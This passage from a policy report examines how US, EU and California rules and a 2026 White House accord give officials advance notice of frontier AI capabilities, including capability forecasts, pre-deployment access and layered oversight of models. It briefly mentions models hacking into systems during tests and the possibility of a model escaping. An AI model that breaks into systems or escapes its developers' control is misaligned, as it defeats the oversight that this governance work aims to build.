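The closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted the center's plan to "conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". The center's agreements with developers date from the Biden administration, and the Trump administration renegotiated them. Officials can learn what a model can do by testing it just before release, but they still have to work out what the next model will do.

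The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the main change in American policy in 2026 to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. In June the president signed an executive order on advanced AI, and the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models, but didn't publish it.

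About four months passed between the announcement and the framework. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the cyber time horizon would have grown 1.8-fold in that time. A government that starts writing its rules when a dangerous model appears will apply them to considerably stronger models. The export controls came sooner, but they took away models that people already had. With a forecast the year before, officials could have drafted a more careful response in advance.

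The administration has since set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, gives the start date as October 15, so the report is due in mid-February 2027. The force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

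Clayton's office also authorises National Intelligence Estimates, so he is well placed to order a recurring forecast of AI capabilities. A single report would soon be out of date. In September the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, told reporters that advances in technology had helped make the proposals of an earlier congressional AI task force "obsolete", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

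A plan can last longer if planners decide in advance what would make them revisit it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress once AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once it automates more than half of AI research. They also want officials to prepare for very fast progress as a contingency, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. A poor forecast would then do less harm, though officials would still need probabilities to decide which preparations to fund first.

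### The estimate Europe asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other means. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and that the European Commission could enforce them a year later.

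The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) comes close to requiring a capability forecast in its safety chapter. Developers that follow it divide risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier needs. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Developers must also explain their assumptions and uncertainty.

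A developer might tell the EU's AI Office in January that it has a 25% chance of exceeding its current tier by September and a 60% chance by the following March. If the office needs six months to arrange specialised outside testing, it would have to start by this March to be ready in September, and it can decide whether a 25% chance is enough reason to do so. If it had to wait for a report that came with the model's release, it could not start until September at the earliest. The estimate also covers models that a developer builds but never releases, because the Code refers to having a model rather than selling one.

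Developers must keep the estimate up to date, along with the rest of their safety framework. They must review the framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it is becoming inadequate, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. The review must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. That period is too short for an official who needs six months to prepare and is updated only once a year, unless developers also send updates between reviews.

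The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, says developers carry out the Code's full risk process around major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. In between, developers run lighter tests at points they set in advance, which can be based on elapsed time, training computation or stage of development. OpenAI's governance framework implements its reporting duty as a decision made every six months.

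The estimates have weaknesses as forecasts. Developers define many of the tiers themselves, so two developers that both answer "early 2027" may be predicting different abilities. Developers also have to estimate a date only for the next tier up. Once a developer has reached the highest tier it has defined for a risk, it no longer has to give an estimate for that risk, even if its models keep getting more dangerous.

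The annual review checks whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, but the company doesn't have to compare its old estimates with what happened. After a few years, the AI Office could score each company's estimates itself, because it receives an unredacted copy of every version of the framework within five business days, with a dated list of changes. The public can't check the estimates unless companies publish them.

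The Code also describes information about future plans as subject to change. This should make companies more willing to give honest estimates that could turn out wrong, but it also gives them an excuse for careless ones unless someone checks the estimates against what happens.

METR (2025) wrote a template for developers, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section for recording estimated timelines to higher tiers.

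### California's reports on internal models

According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, California's SB 53 requires large developers to privately send government agencies summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Reports made at release can miss this risk entirely. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic was using "Model 2" with no plans to release it. A thief could steal such a model, or it could speed up the development of more dangerous ones, without any release to trigger a report.

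The summaries describe the risk from models a company already has, so they are assessments, not forecasts. They could still give officials early notice of what the public will be able to use in a few months. How useful they are will depend on what companies include. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for developers' public disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could comply without giving any probabilities.

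Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. This event trigger applies only after something has gone wrong, though a minor incident may reveal an ability that could later cause a major one. The law itself needs revising as models change, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to advise on which developers the law should cover.

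ARI objects that transparency alone isn't enough. It also notes that the law holds developers to their own published commitments. This could discourage companies from promising to forecast, since only a company that has publicly promised monthly forecasts can get into legal trouble for missing one. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every large developer to forecast and penalising those that produce no forecast or deliberately mislead, but not those whose honest forecasts prove wrong.

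### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and set up an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved. One clause is about keeping models from hacking into systems, as they had in several incidents during tests.

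The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges are voluntary, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce them, though Trump called them "morally binding".

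None of these commitments requires a capability forecast. Only the roadmap concerns the future, and it covers safeguards. Suppose a company promises in its roadmap to protect its model weights better by June 2027. Officials can check then whether it has done so. But to judge beforehand whether June is soon enough, they would need the company's estimate of when it will have a model worth protecting that well.

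Good monitoring during training could partly fill this gap, because it would reveal a dangerous ability before release. But it wouldn't help with safeguards that take longer to build than the rest of the training run. The accord does set up an internal team that could later write forecasts and a board committee that could ask why the company had or hadn't acted on them.

### Why official forecasts may lag

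Governments depend on developers for the newest evidence, and the US government may get it only weeks before the public does. The June executive order set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to plan for a government access period of up to 30 days and notes that the framework is voluntary.

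According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), officials asked for models that were as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development. A nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves less time to prepare. If the government needs six months and gets 30 days' notice, it will finish preparing five months after the release. An early checkpoint would be a less accurate guide to the final model, but a better basis for a forecast because the government would see it sooner.

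Models with downloadable weights appear to be outside the American framework. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release many of the strongest ones. American officials can test these models as soon as they come out, but can't make the developers share evidence earlier, so they have to forecast the models' capabilities without it.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump reversed in January 2025, required companies to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of certain safety tests (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). Somebody who knows the size and start date of a training run can roughly forecast the model's capabilities months before it can be tested. But the order never required specific tests, and a notice based only on computation would miss progress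 from better methods.

Suppose a developer starts a training run in January, finishes a dangerous model in April, lets its staff use it from May and releases it on September 1. Officials would hear about it at very different times.

| Source of notice | When officials could first learn of the danger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report published at release | September 1 | No warning, and nothing on unreleased models |
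| Early access of up to 30 days | Early August | Voluntary |
| California's internal-use summary | With the first summary after May | Depends on how often summaries are due and how candid they are |
| Notice of training plans, as in the 2023 order | Around January | Gives the size of the run, not what the model will do |
| EU estimate of the next tier | Whenever the developer foresees it | Depends on the quality of the developer's forecast |

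Some evidence exists only inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, and say that labs can measure it far more reliably than outsiders can infer it from indirect signals. But a company that measures it alone may fear helping its competitors or attracting regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common ways to measure it, possibly with the government's help. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that governments need to see how the most advanced capabilities are changing. METR's work at Anthropic showed that outsiders can study such data, but that the company may keep the most informative parts from the public.

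Better access to company data can make officials less independent, because those who rely on a company's own numbers may also adopt its assumptions. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. AISI's cyber tests help preserve that independence because the institute writes and runs them itself. It could combine the results with developers' private data and see where the two disagree.

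### Quarterly reports inside a government project

A government that built the most advanced AI itself would have much less trouble getting access. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine how the United States could make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether the project would be a good idea.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever effective compute grows by a set amount or a model shows an ability on a specified list. The regular reports would pick up gradual improvements in how people use existing models. The list would catch a jump caused by a new method that needed no extra compute, if the ability was on the list. She cites company rules as precedents for the compute trigger, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had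 dropped theirs by the time she published.

She would also require teams to report an ability well before it reaches the level at which the project must pause. Urgent reports would go through an emergency channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, the American system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster reporting would help most during a theft or an escape. For a safeguard that takes six months, saving eight hours makes no difference, so the useful part of the proposal is a separate risk team, which would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. The team wouldn't manage the risks it estimated, so it would have less reason to play them down.

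One objection to frequent reports is the work they require, and a government project could have the same trouble Anthropic had with testing every three months. The project could limit this work by running slow human studies only when the results might change a decision.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The reports would show rivals which methods worked, so the government would probably classify them, and few people outside the project could then check or score the forecasts. Other countries, knowing little about the project, might assume the worst and speed up their own projects. Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine the forecasts in private, but the public would have to trust the reviewers.

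Political pressure could distort the forecasts in either direction. Leaders who had promised to beat a rival would want to hear that the next model was close and safe. Staff who tracked foreign AI programmes might exaggerate them to win a larger budget, as the American armed services overestimated Soviet forces. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an anonymous way for technical staff to challenge decisions, and a board of technical experts legally authorised by Congress to stop new training. These would protect people who disagreed with the project's leaders. They would work less well if the president and Congress both wanted the project to go faster, because nobody with power over it would want to hear a worrying forecast.
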